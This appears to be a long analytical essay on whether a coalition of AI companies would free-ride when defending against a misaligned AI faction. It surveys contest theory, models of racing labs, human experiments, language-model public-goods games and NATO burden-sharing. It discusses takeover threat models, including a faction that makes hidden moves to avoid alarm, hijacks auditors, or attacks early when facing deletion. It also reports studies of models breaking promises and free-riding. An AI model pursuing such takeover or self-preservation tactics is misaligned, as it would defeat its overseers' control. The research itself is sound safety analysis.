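Suppose an attack takes 100 days, a defence takes 50, and the defender starts 51 days after the attacker. The attacker wins by one day. If scarcer resources make both attack and defence take 50% longer, the attack takes 150 days and the defence is ready on day 126, so the defender survives.

Each AGI in this model defends only itself and doesn't help the others, so none can free-ride. Adding more defenders still makes victory harder for the attacker, because it has to divide its resources and beat every one of them in time. Even with an independent 90 per cent chance of beating each of nine defenders, the attacker would have only about a 39 per cent chance of beating them all. The chances would not be independent if the defenders all ran the same vulnerable software, which is why Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein favour a more varied population of AIs.

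This reverses the earlier weakest-link problem, in which the coalition had to defend every point. Which version applies depends on what the faction needs. A faction seeking permanent control may have to disable every rival that could stop it, while one trying to release a pathogen may need access to only one badly guarded laboratory.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also draw on research suggesting that attackers have the advantage in cybersecurity when both sides invest little. If each side finds one flaw in a large program, they will probably find different ones, and the attack will succeed. A defender that finds nearly all the flaws can stop most attacks. Free-riding could therefore be especially harmful if it keeps investment in defence at the low levels where attackers have the advantage.

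They leave contest success functions to future work and think existing models from the economics of conflict would fit a conflict between AGIs and humanity better than their own. Their defence of a world with many AGIs allows for most of them being misaligned, so it is not really an argument that an aligned majority would hold together.

*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes a world in which many people control AGIs that follow orders. Each owner can hide, improve their AGI and attack first, and whoever attacks first probably wins. The owners could therefore use their aligned systems against one another, and they need an agreement among themselves before they can worry about a common enemy.

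*AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (Otto and SammyDMartin, 2025) examines how AI that does what its operators intend could defend against a system capable of taking over. It distinguishes a slow takeover, in which an AI becomes integrated into many systems before striking, from a rapid attack on existing weaknesses. The defences it considers cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and physical infrastructure. A coalition would have to provide roughly these defences, and different parties own different parts of them.

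### Models with one human side, and models with no enemy

Two formal models include a conflict between humans and AI but treat the humans as one party. In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026), human authorities choose whether to trust an AGI or pre-empt it, and the AGI chooses whether to cooperate or fight. If the AGI does at least as well by confronting humans as by leaving them alone, the only equilibrium is conflict. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) uses bargaining theory, and human influence comes from the resources people supply to the AI and the losses they can impose on it. Because both models assume that humans are united, they leave out free-riding, such as one of nine chip suppliers preferring to keep selling to the AI, which would make a threat to cut off chips much weaker.

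*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) contains the closest formal model of the coalition's own incentives. In the model, several labs compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of a catastrophe, which Gan interprets as the result of misalignment. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to put into making its AI more capable. Faster capabilities research brings the prize forward and improves that lab's chance of winning it, but leaves less time for safety research. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out every lab's stake.

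A racing lab compares the benefits and costs of one more month of delay. With three labs of equal size, each counts only a third of the reduction in danger from slowing down, but it bears the whole cost of falling behind. In symmetric equilibrium, labs stop slowing down when the hazard saved by another month equals

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to lose. Gan's figures are N = 3, r = 0.25 per cent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, which give 8.3 per cent a month. Under a common rule, the labs would accept the delay for a saving of only r, or 0.25 per cent.

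Gan then removes each force separately:

| What remains | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalry, and each lab ignores the danger to others | 50% | 75% |
| Rivalry only | 3.1% | 33% |
| Each lab ignores the danger to others, but no rivalry | 0.33% | 12% |
| Neither (a common rule) | 0.06% | 6% |

Ignoring the danger to others is a form of free-riding that, on its own, adds only six percentage points to the risk. It adds much more when labs are also rivals, because each lab weighs its full private gain from speed against only a third of the danger. A model of free-riding that omits the market race could therefore leave out most of the problem.

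These numbers are illustrative. The 75 per cent figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the strength of rivalry so that racing labs would choose to spend 50 per cent. Gan also fixed safety spending at 5 per cent, so the model can't be used to test whether labs would choose to spend too little on safety. When Gan raises safety spending to 25 per cent for every lab, the risk falls to 54 per cent. It would fall further if the labs didn't respond by racing faster.

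The catastrophe in Gan's model doesn't react to the labs' defences, whereas a strategic faction could attack harder when those defences are weak or give up when they are strong.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that choose how to divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, they put more into speed and the risk of doom increases. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them. A firm that stays out would suffer from a catastrophe anyway, so it may as well try to win (UChicago Harris, 2026).

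The two models disagree somewhat about whether one company's caution can slow its competitors. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a credible commitment to caution can lead competitors to slow down too. In Gan's baseline, a little restraint by one lab does not change its rivals' pace, and greater restraint slows them only partly. If the prize were smaller relative to what labs keep anyway, a little restraint would make the rivals speed up.

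### Which contest model fits

Writers on AI have made arguments about what companies want and how attacks might work. Applying these arguments to a contest between groups requires a further inference, which depends on several features of the case.

Survival is close to a public prize, while market share and influence are private. A private prize can strengthen or weaken the coalition, depending on how members pursue it. In the strategy-stealing calculation, each unit spent on winning the private prize also counted toward the effort against the faction. In Gan's model, labs pursue the prize by diverting computing power from other uses and speeding up the work that creates the danger.

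It therefore matters whether a defence benefits the company that funds it. Guarding a model against theft protects the company's own trade secrets as well as other companies, so even a selfish company will do some of it. When a company publishes a method for detecting deception, most of the benefit goes to others. Customers may pay for some kinds of defence, and CNAS (2026), a report from a US security think tank, notes that users' demand for safety and security may vary with a company's business model. A hospital buying a system for patient records would probably pay more for security than someone using a free chatbot.

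None of these writers measures how quickly the marginal cost of defence rises. Gan assumes that half of safety learning needs no dedicated computing power and that the other half has square-root returns, so four times the computing power only doubles that half. Square-root returns correspond to a cost elasticity of one, which favours larger coalitions when the prize is public. But this carries over only if each lab's work adds to what the others have learned, which doesn't happen when nine labs each rediscover the same method.

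Free-riding would disappear if members were already spending all they could. In the earlier example, that required each member to value victory at a hundred times what it owned. Extinction may well be that bad, but companies also have to believe the threat is real. A member that sees a 10 per cent chance that a misaligned faction exists acts as if its stake were a tenth as large, so it would need to value victory at a thousand times what it owned.

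If marginal cost is constant, and one member is certain that the faction exists while the other eight think the chance is 10 per cent, the coalition does as well as if all nine were certain, because the convinced member would have done all the spending anyway. With a cost elasticity of one, persuading the other eight helps a lot, raising the coalition's chance of winning from 57 per cent to 75 per cent. If all nine think the chance that the faction exists is 10 per cent, the coalition wins 49 per cent of the time. These figures assume that the faction does exist, and that it and the members put the same value on winning.

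*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) assumes that the two countries in its model perceive the risks the same way. It finds that cooperation becomes more stable when the perceived downsides of acceleration outweigh the advantage of being first, and concludes that cooperation requires common knowledge of the risks. A misaligned faction would have a strong reason to prevent that common knowledge. *More thoughts on the human AGI war* endorses the view that an AGI would make slow, hidden moves that never trigger a collective alarm, and that humans would be unlikely to form a unified force.

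Some misaligned systems may reveal themselves too early, however. Otto and SammyDMartin point out that a model facing deletion may prefer a small chance of success to certain defeat, and that other models may overestimate their chances. Both writers think it plausible that the first threats will be no stronger than humanity. A failed attack by a weak system could do more than reports to create agreement, but it would do less if each company concluded only that a competitor had been careless.

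### A divided faction, or one that starts inside the coalition

A misaligned faction loses much of its advantage if its members free-ride on one another. Copies of one model might easily stay unified because they reason alike. But they could still have different goals, for instance if each copy's only goal is to finish its own task.

Misaligned systems also have to trust one another without being caught. A human posing as an AI could infiltrate a channel they use to identify allies and exchange plans. People can also offer rewards for informing, and one informer may be enough. If each of nine systems had an independent 5 per cent chance of reporting the plot, the chance that at least one would report it is 37 per cent. With 50 systems, it is 92 per cent. For copies of the same model, these chances would be far from independent, because if one copy is loyal to the plot, the others probably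 are too.

The other premise, that the faction is outside the coalition, looks weaker because a misaligned system would most likely begin inside a member company's own computers. In a standard group contest, a member that does nothing merely fails to help, but here its neglect could strengthen the adversary.

In the earlier case, nine members and a faction each have 10 units of resources and value winning at 100. The divided coalition wins 68 per cent of the time. If one member is careless and the faction takes over its 10 units, the faction has 20 and the coalition's chance falls to 55 per cent. The careless member loses about 13 units of expected benefit, plus the 10 units it owned, while its eight allies lose about 105 between them. The careless member would therefore refuse to spend 30 units on a precaution, even if the precaution was worth far more to the coalition. If the faction copied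 a model instead of seizing computers, the owner would lose even less, because it would still have the original.

Gan's model fits careless AI companies better than Baik and Lee's model of sabotage, because the danger comes from each lab's own research. Members in Baik and Lee's model deliberately harm their own side, but a company can be careless without wanting to lose. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) makes a legal argument that also fits better, calling the situation a classic free-rider problem. It argues that one developer's carelessness could devastate the whole industry, and that developers take too little care because most of the loss would fall on competitors.

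In *The Polarity Problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that more AIs make it harder for any one of them to defeat all the rest. In Gan's baseline, going from two labs to three raises the risk of catastrophe from 53 to 75 per cent. These views may be compatible. Having more companies may protect a coalition once an attack is under way, but it also gives a misaligned faction more places to start and pushes companies to race harder beforehand. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein doubt that adding more AGI projects would improve safety overall.

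### The optimistic case

The coalition might be much smaller than nine. Only a few companies can afford to train the most capable models, so a handful of them and their governments could supply most of a common defence. Olson thought that groups this small, whose members notice when others don't contribute, might provide some of what they need. The defenders may also have time to organise if no single AI pulls far ahead. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (Millidge, 2026) gives reasons to expect this, including physical limits on hardware, narrow gaps between competitors and diminishing returns to intelligence.

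They would also all have a great deal to lose. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-maximising firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety improves at a fixed rate. When the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits permanently. If the risk is low enough, both firms race. If it is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium, because the leader would rather pause and let its rival catch up than keep raising the danger. At intermediate levels, either racing or restraint can be an equilibrium, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

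This is a serious argument against assuming that rivals always race, and it doesn't depend on a treaty or goodwill. It works partly because a leader with only one rival can halt the most dangerous research by pausing. If nine companies were level at the frontier, eight would still be working after one paused. Restraint is also harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, since a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. No firm in the model spends anything on safety, so the result applies to restraint but not to contributions to a shared defence. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms may hold back for a less cooperative reason, to free-ride on what their rivals learn by deploying first.

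Sharing research would remove some of the rivalry. Gan shows that if every lab immediately published its capabilities findings, no lab could get ahead and each would bear the full danger added by its own work, so all of them would slow to the pace a common rule would set. Real companies publish late and keep some results private. Publication would also give the findings to foreign rivals, and to a misaligned faction, which the model doesn't include.

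AI may help allies reach agreements. *TASRA* (2023), a survey of large-scale risks from AI, proposes research on an assistant called Medi that helps two people cooperate in an online game. Medi can offer both players a contract that takes effect only if each accepts it. Such a contract would help allies share a burden when none of them wants to commit first. They could still disagree about who should contribute, and any of them could reject the terms.

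An AI auditor could also inspect a company's private records and tell its allies only whether it had kept its promises, which would make the rewards and penalties of the previous section much easier to apply. But the allies would have to trust the auditor just when they suspected that some AI systems were misaligned, and a faction that controlled the auditor could hide its own growth or turn honest members against one another. The allies could reduce this risk by using several auditors with unrelated designs, but someone would have to pay to build them.

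## Experiments with people and with language models

In theory, two allies who will split a private prize equally spend half as much between them as their single opponent does. Ke and colleagues tested this with 240 students in Munich in 2010, and the allies did much better than the theory predicts. Their experiment is the closest laboratory match to a divided coalition facing one adversary.

### Two allies against one player

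Players competed in groups of three for a prize of 450 points, with two allied against the third. Each player could spend up to 250 points. An on-screen wheel of fortune picked the winning side, with segments proportional to each side's spending. Allies could not communicate, and the software reshuffled the groups in each of the 12 rounds, so players could not count on having the same partner again. In one version of the game, winning allies split the prize equally. In another, they fought a second contest against each other for all of it.

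The table compares the predictions with average spending in the last six rounds. The actual chances of winning are calculated from this average spending.

| If the allies win, they | Allies spend: predicted | Allies spend: actual | Opponent spends: predicted | Opponent spends: actual | Allies win: predicted | Allies win: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split the prize | 50 | 148 | 100 | 137 | 33% | 52% |
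| Fight over the prize | 18 | 134 | 72 | 165 | 20% | 45% |

Allies who expected to split the prize each spent 16.4 per cent of its value, and their opponent spent 30.5 per cent. Together the allies spent about three times the predicted amount, while the opponent spent just over a third more than predicted, so the two sides spent nearly the same.

The prospect of an internal fight should have cut the allies' spending by almost two-thirds, but it fell by only about a tenth, which could easily be chance. Ke and colleagues can only guess why. Allies may have spent heavily to show their partner how badly they wanted to win, hoping to discourage the partner in the second contest. Or they may have enjoyed the game and wanted to play again.

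Some players did free-ride. In a questionnaire afterwards, about a third of the allies who were going to split the prize agreed that they had tried to spend less than their partner and benefit from the partner's effort, as did 48 per cent of those who expected to fight over it. The players who admitted this had spent less than the others.

If one money-maximising person had decided for both allies, each side would have spent 112.5 in equilibrium. The two allies together spent more than that, 148, but so do real people who decide alone. When Ke and colleagues had single players fight one-on-one for the same prize, each spent about 180 in the later rounds. The allies had the same total stake and spent roughly a fifth less. The comparison is rough, because the allies faced a less aggressive opponent and only 24 students played the one-on-one version. Still, it suggests that disunity modestly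 reduced the allies' spending, which the comparison with 112.5 hides.

The extra spending hurt the opponent more than it hurt the allies. At these averages, each ally could expect about 43 points after costs instead of the predicted 50, while the opponent could expect about 80 instead of 200.

The allies' solidarity seems to have ended once they won. In the later rounds, former allies spent a total of 76 per cent of the prize on fighting each other, and strangers in the one-on-one contest spent 80 per cent. Theory predicts 50 per cent for both. Players were no gentler towards a partner who had fought hard against the common enemy. In the early rounds they spent more against such a partner, probably because they expected a tougher fight.

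### Larger groups win more often

*Intergroup Conflict and Intra-group Punishment in an Experimental Contest Game* (Abbink, Brandts and colleagues, 2010) tested the base model's most surprising prediction, that a group of any size spends no more than one person would. Groups spent substantially more than individuals, and both spent more than the equilibrium amount.

Sheremeta's review gives more detail on this experiment and a similar one by Ahn and colleagues. Some contests set one person against four, and others set four against four. The group's total effort rose with its size, so a lone player was unlikely to beat four opponents. Groups of four spent up to five times the predicted amount, which is high even for a united coalition. In the base model with a public prize, two groups of four would spend four times as much if each acted as one party as they would if their members decided separately.

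In other experiments, the smaller group had a theoretical advantage but still lost more often than it won. In one by Kugler and colleagues, three people faced five, and the winners split the prize equally. In theory, each member of the smaller group would contribute 7.8 units and each member of the larger group 2.8, giving the larger group about a 37 per cent chance of winning. In practice, the larger group was more likely to win. In an earlier game between a group of three and a group of five, each player could contribute everything or nothing. Members of the larger group did contribute less, but their group still won more often because it had more members. Levine and Palfrey found the same pattern in experimental elections.

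Sheremeta concludes that the larger group won more often in every experiment on the question up to 2015, including those where theory favours the smaller group. This is good evidence against the strict form of the group-size paradox, at least for small groups. The result fits the models with rising marginal cost better than the base model, but rising cost cannot be the reason, because the subjects mostly paid a constant cost per unit.

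It is weaker evidence that disunity does no harm. Members of larger groups still tended to contribute less each, and Sheremeta cites work by Kugler and Bornstein in which a single player who replaced a group was usually more likely to win than the opposing group. A misaligned faction with the same resources as the coalition might have that advantage, but a faction with a ninth of the coalition's resources would be closer to the lone player facing four.

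People may also try harder for a group they have chosen. Sheremeta reports that effort rose further in a 2015 experiment by Herbst, Konrad and Morath, in which subjects could decide whether to join a group. This matters for a voluntary coalition of companies because most experiments assign people to teams. However, the people who choose to join may be those who would have tried hard anyway.

Contests between groups also raise effort outside the laboratory. In 1993 Erev and colleagues paid people to pick oranges, basing pay on individual output, an equal share of the team's output, or a team share with a bonus for beating another team. Competition between teams raised output by 35 per cent. Output also rose over time when teams competed and tended to fall when they didn't.

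### Who free-rides, and what stops them

The subjects overspent, but the theory more accurately predicted which of them would spend the most. Sheremeta compared groups with one strongly motivated member and two weaker ones under the three rules for combining effort. When efforts were added together or only the largest one counted, the strong member contributed more and the weaker ones were more likely to free-ride. Some strong players ended up with less money than their weaker partners, which Olson called the exploitation of the great by the small. When only the smallest effort counted, members learned to match one another and almost nobody free-rode. Groups spent the most when efforts were added together.

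Weakest-link groups did even better when they could talk, and most reached a very high level of cooperation. This supports the view that their main problem is coordination. The result is mildly encouraging for companies that guard copies of the same dangerous model, provided they can observe and discuss one another's precautions.

Several remedies worked in group contests:

- Dividing the prize in proportion to effort raised individual effort, as the theory predicts.
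- Letting members fine free-riders raised spending to as much as nine times the equilibrium in the experiment by Abbink and colleagues.
- Group leaders could raise or lower their members' effort by recommending a level. Members followed the advice especially closely when the leader's own pay did not depend on the outcome.

The result on leadership suggests that a coordinator with no commercial stake could have some influence over a coalition of rivals, even without the power to punish.

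Punishment and communication also made the contests more wasteful, because both sides used them and then spent more. A group of four spending nine times the equilibrium amount would be spending more than twice what it would spend as a united party facing another united party. Subjects in one experiment kept choosing to communicate even though it lowered their earnings.

### Defending against attackers

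A coalition resisting a takeover is trying to keep what it already has, whereas both sides in the contests above are competing for a new prize. De Dreu, Gross and colleagues designed a game for this situation and ran it with 276 people in 2016 or shortly before (*In-Group Defense, Out-Group Aggression, and Coordination Failures in Intergroup Conflict*).

Three attackers faced three defenders, and each player had 20 experimental euros. Players put money into their own group's pool and never got it back. If the attackers' pool was larger, they took everything the defenders had not spent, leaving the defenders with nothing for that round. Otherwise, all players kept what they had left.

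Defenders contributed about 10.6 euros each and attackers 7.8, and the attackers won 22.5 per cent of the time. Almost all defenders contributed something, but 23 per cent of attackers in one experiment and 31 per cent in the other contributed nothing.

According to later work by some of the same researchers, if each group in this game acted as one player, defenders would contribute 7.25 each and attackers 5.4, and attackers would win 37.5 per cent of the time. The actual defenders, who were divided, spent almost 50 per cent more than this and survived more often. The 2016 paper used higher predictions, of around 10 euros for each side, and concluded that attackers contributed too little. Its predictions also gave attackers a better chance of winning than they had in practice.

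De Dreu and colleagues tested whether attackers lost because they lacked motivation or because they coordinated badly. When players could punish members of their own group, the share of attackers who contributed nothing fell from 23 to 13 per cent and the attackers' total contributions rose, but they won no more often. In a separate experiment, the members of each group decided one after another, and each could see the earlier decisions. This raised the attackers' success rate from 20 to 35 per cent, while the defenders' contributions hardly changed. Attackers needed to strike together at the right moment, and steady moderate contributions were wasted whenever the defence was a little stronger.

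These results are less reassuring for a coalition that faces a unified adversary. The defenders did well partly because their attackers coordinated badly. A unified adversary does not have that weakness, and it can choose to attack only when the defence looks thin.

The review *Political games of attack and defence* reports that attackers succeed about 30 per cent of the time across experiments of this kind. It attributes the defenders' advantage to a weaker free-rider problem and a stronger sense of belonging to the group.

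The advantage is not very stable. De Dreu, Gross and Reddmann (2022), in *Environmental stress increases out-group aggression and intergroup conflict in humans*, ran longer contests and added a 40 per cent risk that players would lose whatever they had not spent. When this risk applied to the attackers, they contributed 11 euros each instead of 7.8, free-rode less and coordinated better. Their success rate rose from 39 to 76 per cent, well above the equilibrium prediction of 53 per cent. The same risk had little effect on defenders' contributions.

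A misaligned AI system facing deletion would be in a similar position to these attackers. In these experiments, the defenders did not increase their efforts enough to compensate, even after many rounds against the same attackers.

### When defenders can leave

Players in those games could not leave their group. *Prosocial preferences can escalate intergroup conflicts by countering selfish motivations to leave* reports three experiments, with 602 participants in total, in which defenders could leave instead of fighting. More of them left when leaving cost less. Defenders who disliked risk were more likely to leave, while those who cared about others' welfare, or whose fellow members could not leave, were more likely to stay.

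Some of those who stayed in the coalition then contributed less than they could and relied partly on the others, so membership alone is a poor measure of commitment. Similarly, a company might sign a joint defence agreement and do little under it.

The comparison fits better if leaving offers some protection, as it did in the experiment, where a defender could save itself by paying to leave. A company that left a coalition would gain nothing if the faction could seize control everywhere, but it might still leave if it thought the danger was remote or hoped to make a separate deal.

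### Why people contribute so much

Sheremeta groups the explanations for overspending into excessive competitiveness, excessive cooperativeness and loyalty to one's own group. These explanations have different implications for companies and governments.

People overspend in contests even when they have no allies. In 30 experiments on contests between individuals, the median overspend was 72 per cent. This seems to come partly from the pleasure of winning and partly from a wish to earn more than others or from mistakes. Sheremeta doubts that these causes fully explain overspending by groups, because groups overspend by much more than individuals do.

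Mistakes could account for part of that difference. In the experiment by Ke and colleagues, each ally could contribute from 0 to 250 points and was predicted to contribute about 25, so there was far more room to err upwards than downwards. An ally choosing at random would have averaged 125. But mistakes alone cannot explain why the single opponent spent 137, more than both the predicted 100 and the random average.

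The pleasure of winning explains some of the evidence poorly. When Ke and colleagues doubled the prize to 900 points, spending roughly doubled too. If players had valued winning as a fixed bonus on top of the prize, spending would have risen by a smaller proportion, because the bonus would not have doubled with the prize. The doubling is easier to explain if people set their spending as a fraction of the prize or of the maximum they may spend, which the experimenters also doubled.

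There is better evidence that conflict with outsiders makes people more cooperative within their group. *Perceived Level of Threat and Cooperation* describes team games in which contributions always help the contributor's own side and, in one version, also harm a rival side. Earlier work with such games found more cooperation in that version. *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict* treats it as well established that exposure to conflict makes people more helpful towards members of their own group, but it is less clear that their underlying preferences change. Sheremeta adds that hostility towards outsiders is less common in experiments than generosity towards insiders.

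Loyalty would help explain why allies contributed so much, and the results on former allies suggest that this loyalty depends on having an enemy to fight. The experiments cannot show whether organisations would be loyal in the same way. Employees of an AI company may be loyal to the company, or to humanity, without being loyal to a coalition of its competitors.

Mistakes and the pleasure of winning are also less likely to drive the budget of a large company, where several people must approve and answer for the spending, so it seems unwise to assume that a coalition of companies would spend three or five times what the theory predicts. A more cautious reading is that people do free-ride to some degree, but less than the theory predicts, even under conditions that favour free-riding, with no communication and no lasting relationships.

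The stakes were also tiny. Subjects in Munich earned about 14 euros for an hour's work. Doubling a small prize doubled their effort, but that is weak evidence of what happens when the prize is survival and the effort takes a large part of a company's computing power. In the attack-and-defence games, people spent money that the experimenters had just given them and that had no other use during the game, whereas a company's best engineers could be doing other work.

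Apart from the elections, the contests described above had groups of at most five members, and most of the subjects were students. A coalition of nine companies is not much larger, but each company has competitors, customers and shareholders that would give it other priorities. The subjects also could not use their spending on defence to get ahead of their partners, and contributing did not make them fall behind their partners in another market.

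The single opponent in the two-against-one experiment was a person, who overspent like the others. An opponent who calculated the best reply would not necessarily have been more dangerous. Against the allies' 148 points, that opponent would have spent 110, and the allies would have won 57 per cent of the time. The opponent would have been more dangerous if it had valued the prize more or needed fewer points for each unit of effort, but Ke and colleagues varied neither.

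### Language models in public-goods games

Companies may come to rely on AI agents to decide how much to contribute to a common defence, and a misaligned faction may itself consist of many agents that have to cooperate. Experiments on how language models treat one another are relevant to both cases. Most of them use the public-goods game, in which players put money into a shared pot and the experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally, regardless of who contributed. The game usually has no opponent, so most of these experiments don't test free-riding under attack.

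In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of the same model played for 15 rounds. Each copy received 20 tokens per round and chose between a group whose members could reward or punish each other and a group without such powers. The experimenters multiplied each group's pot by 1.6. If all seven copies were in the same group, a contributed token returned only about 0.23 tokens to its contributor, so a selfish player would give nothing. The prompts set no goal, and the copies could not talk to each other.

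The researchers compared ordinary chat models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They counted a contribution of 5 tokens or fewer as free-riding.

| Model | Type | Average contribution (out of 20) | Free-riding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Ordinary | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Ordinary | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Ordinary | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | Ordinary | 13.7 | 0% |
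| o3-mini, high reasoning | Reasoning | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | Reasoning | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | Reasoning | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | Reasoning | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | Reasoning | 5.4 | 69% |

People in the 2006 experiment that inspired this design contributed 18.3 tokens on average. They relied mainly on punishment, whereas the models gave more rewards than punishments.

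Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning often leads models to do what is individually rational but collectively harmful. The models' explanations for their choices support this. Copies of o1-mini wrote that contributing nothing would maximise their own payoff, while Llama tended to write about raising the project's earnings.

But the table doesn't show that more reasoning always means less cooperation. For o3-mini, the average contribution rose with the amount of reasoning, and there was no free-riding at the medium setting. The high setting and o1-preview were each run only once because of their cost. All the reasoning models in the study came from OpenAI, so something else about how it trained them might explain the difference.

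### Whether rivalry makes models cooperate

Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, had language model agents play tournaments of repeated prisoner's dilemmas. In each round, a player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In one tournament there were no teams and every agent played every other. In another, the agents were split into two teams of three and played only members of the rival team. In a third, they played both teammates and rivals while the teams competed for the higher score.

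The table gives the share of moves in which agents cooperated.

| Model | No teams | Rivals only | Teammates and rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi-4 reasoning | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito 14B | 50% | 59% | 55% |

Qwen3 and Phi-4 cooperated most in the combined tournament, mainly because they cooperated with their teammates. Rivalry alone had little effect on Qwen3's cooperation and made Phi-4 less cooperative. Cogito showed no clear preference for its own team and did worst on questions about the rules and the state of the game, so its high cooperation may not have been strategic.

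The experiment cannot show how much of the gains came from having a rival and how much from being told to seek a high team score. In the tournament without teams, the prompt told each agent to get the highest personal score. In the combined tournament, it also told each agent to get the highest group score. Two teammates who both cooperated earned their team six points a round, compared with five if only one did and two if neither did, so an agent that cooperated with a teammate was following its instructions.

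The effect of instructions may be the more useful finding for a coalition of companies. An agent told to maximise its own company's profit may not become any more generous when the coalition faces an external enemy. Agents told to protect the coalition may cooperate, but the companies would first have to agree to give that instruction, which is the hard part.

*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) examines stakes, observed norms and reputation as reasons for this favouritism. None of the experiments with language models described here has several agents defend themselves against one unified opponent.

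### How far the older results still hold

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran their games between January and March 2025, and developers have since replaced the models used. Cooperation does not seem to change in a predictable direction from one generation of models to the next. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) finds, across 38 games, that models from different developers and generations have become more alike in how they compete but not in how they cooperate. Results for o1-mini are therefore a poor guide to how a current model will behave, even one from the same company.

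*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (August 2026) reports different results for public-goods games from those in *Corrupted by Reasoning*. Seven of eleven models ended the game contributing more than they had at the start, three didn't change and one contributed less. People usually start fairly high and then cut back as they notice others free-riding. In a simple simulation of people who match what others give, contributions fell from 48 to 7 per cent of their money. Most of the models started close to the human level, but none was still close by the last round.

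Punishment often helps human groups, but in this benchmark, contributions fell the furthest among the models that spent the most on punishing others. This correlation doesn't show that punishment caused the fall, because falling contributions might have provoked the punishment. Still, if AI agents ran a common defence, it would be risky to assume that letting them fine each other would work as well as it does among people.

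A model can contribute steadily without understanding the stakes. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) studies a game in which a group must reach a target to avoid a collective loss. If a prompt gives both the target and the number of rounds, an agent can divide the target by the number of rounds and contribute an equal share each time. It will look cooperative even if it would contribute the same amount when the danger was trivial or everyone else had stopped contributing. This is hard to detect in groups made up of copies of one model, because all the copies follow the same rule. Such an agent might contribute reliably in ordinary times but fail to increase its effort when an attack begins.

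Models' promises to one another are not much of a safeguard either. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) tests more recent models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and finds that they easily break public promises when it is in their interest. This looks more like self-interest than sabotage, because the models seldom lie in ways that hurt both themselves and the group. In groups of five, such lies occurred at average rates of 3 to 14 per cent, depending on the model, and never in the public-goods game.

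The same self-interest could weaken a misaligned faction. The seven players in each game of *Corrupted by Reasoning* were copies of one model, and copies of o1-mini still failed to cooperate in most rounds. Being identical was not enough to make them act as one party. But they had no shared goal and no way to communicate, and a faction that had formed would probably have both.

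## Defence spending in military alliances

Governments in a military alliance face the same choice as participants in the free-riding experiments, but with several per cent of national income at stake instead of a few euros. The United States, Canada and ten European countries founded the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) in 1949 to deter the Soviet Union. Its members promise to treat an attack on one as an attack on all, and NATO publishes what each spends on defence.

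By the 1960s many observers thought that the United States was carrying too much of NATO's defence burden. The alliance also repeatedly fielded fewer divisions than its members had declared necessary. The economists Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser argued that free-riding explained both problems.

### Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis

Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, imagine two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, that pay the same price for a unit of defence and both benefit in full from every unit. Big Atlantis values defence more. Suppose, using invented figures, that Big Atlantis would buy 100 units if it had no ally, and Little Atlantis 40. If they kept buying these amounts as allies, each would have the benefit of 140 units, which is more than either thinks worth paying for, so both cut back. Big Atlantis stops cutting when the total reaches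 100. Little Atlantis wouldn't pay to raise the total above 40, so it buys nothing and Big Atlantis buys all 100 units.

The alliance ends up with 100 units, exactly what Big Atlantis would have bought alone, which is too little for the pair. Big Atlantis would value one more unit at about its cost, and Little Atlantis would also benefit from it, so both could gain by splitting the bill. But each ally stops buying where its own benefit from another unit equals the cost.

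The extreme result that small allies spend nothing also appears in the simplest contest model, where only the member that values winning most contributes. Unlike the contest model, the alliance model has no enemy that responds to what the allies do. In practice, small allies do spend something. Olson and Zeckhauser attribute this to the income effect and to rising marginal cost, since conventional forces become more expensive as a country calls up more of its population.

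The burden is still disproportionate. Suppose Big Atlantis has twice as many people as Little Atlantis, is otherwise identical, and supplies twice as much defence, which seems fair. Another unit would be worth twice as much to Big Atlantis, because twice as many people would benefit, but it would cost either country the same to supply. So either Big Atlantis will want to supply more or Little Atlantis will want to supply less.

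### The 1964 test

If the model is right, larger allies should spend a larger share of their income on defence. Olson and Zeckhauser ranked 14 NATO members by their gross national product in 1964 and by the percentage of it they budgeted for defence. The United States came first in both rankings, with 9.0 per cent, and Luxembourg came last in both, with 1.7 per cent. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly and around 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.490. Unrelated rankings of 14 countries would give a figure that high less than 5 per cent of the time. The correlation for 1960 was 0.635. Differences in income per head did not explain the pattern.

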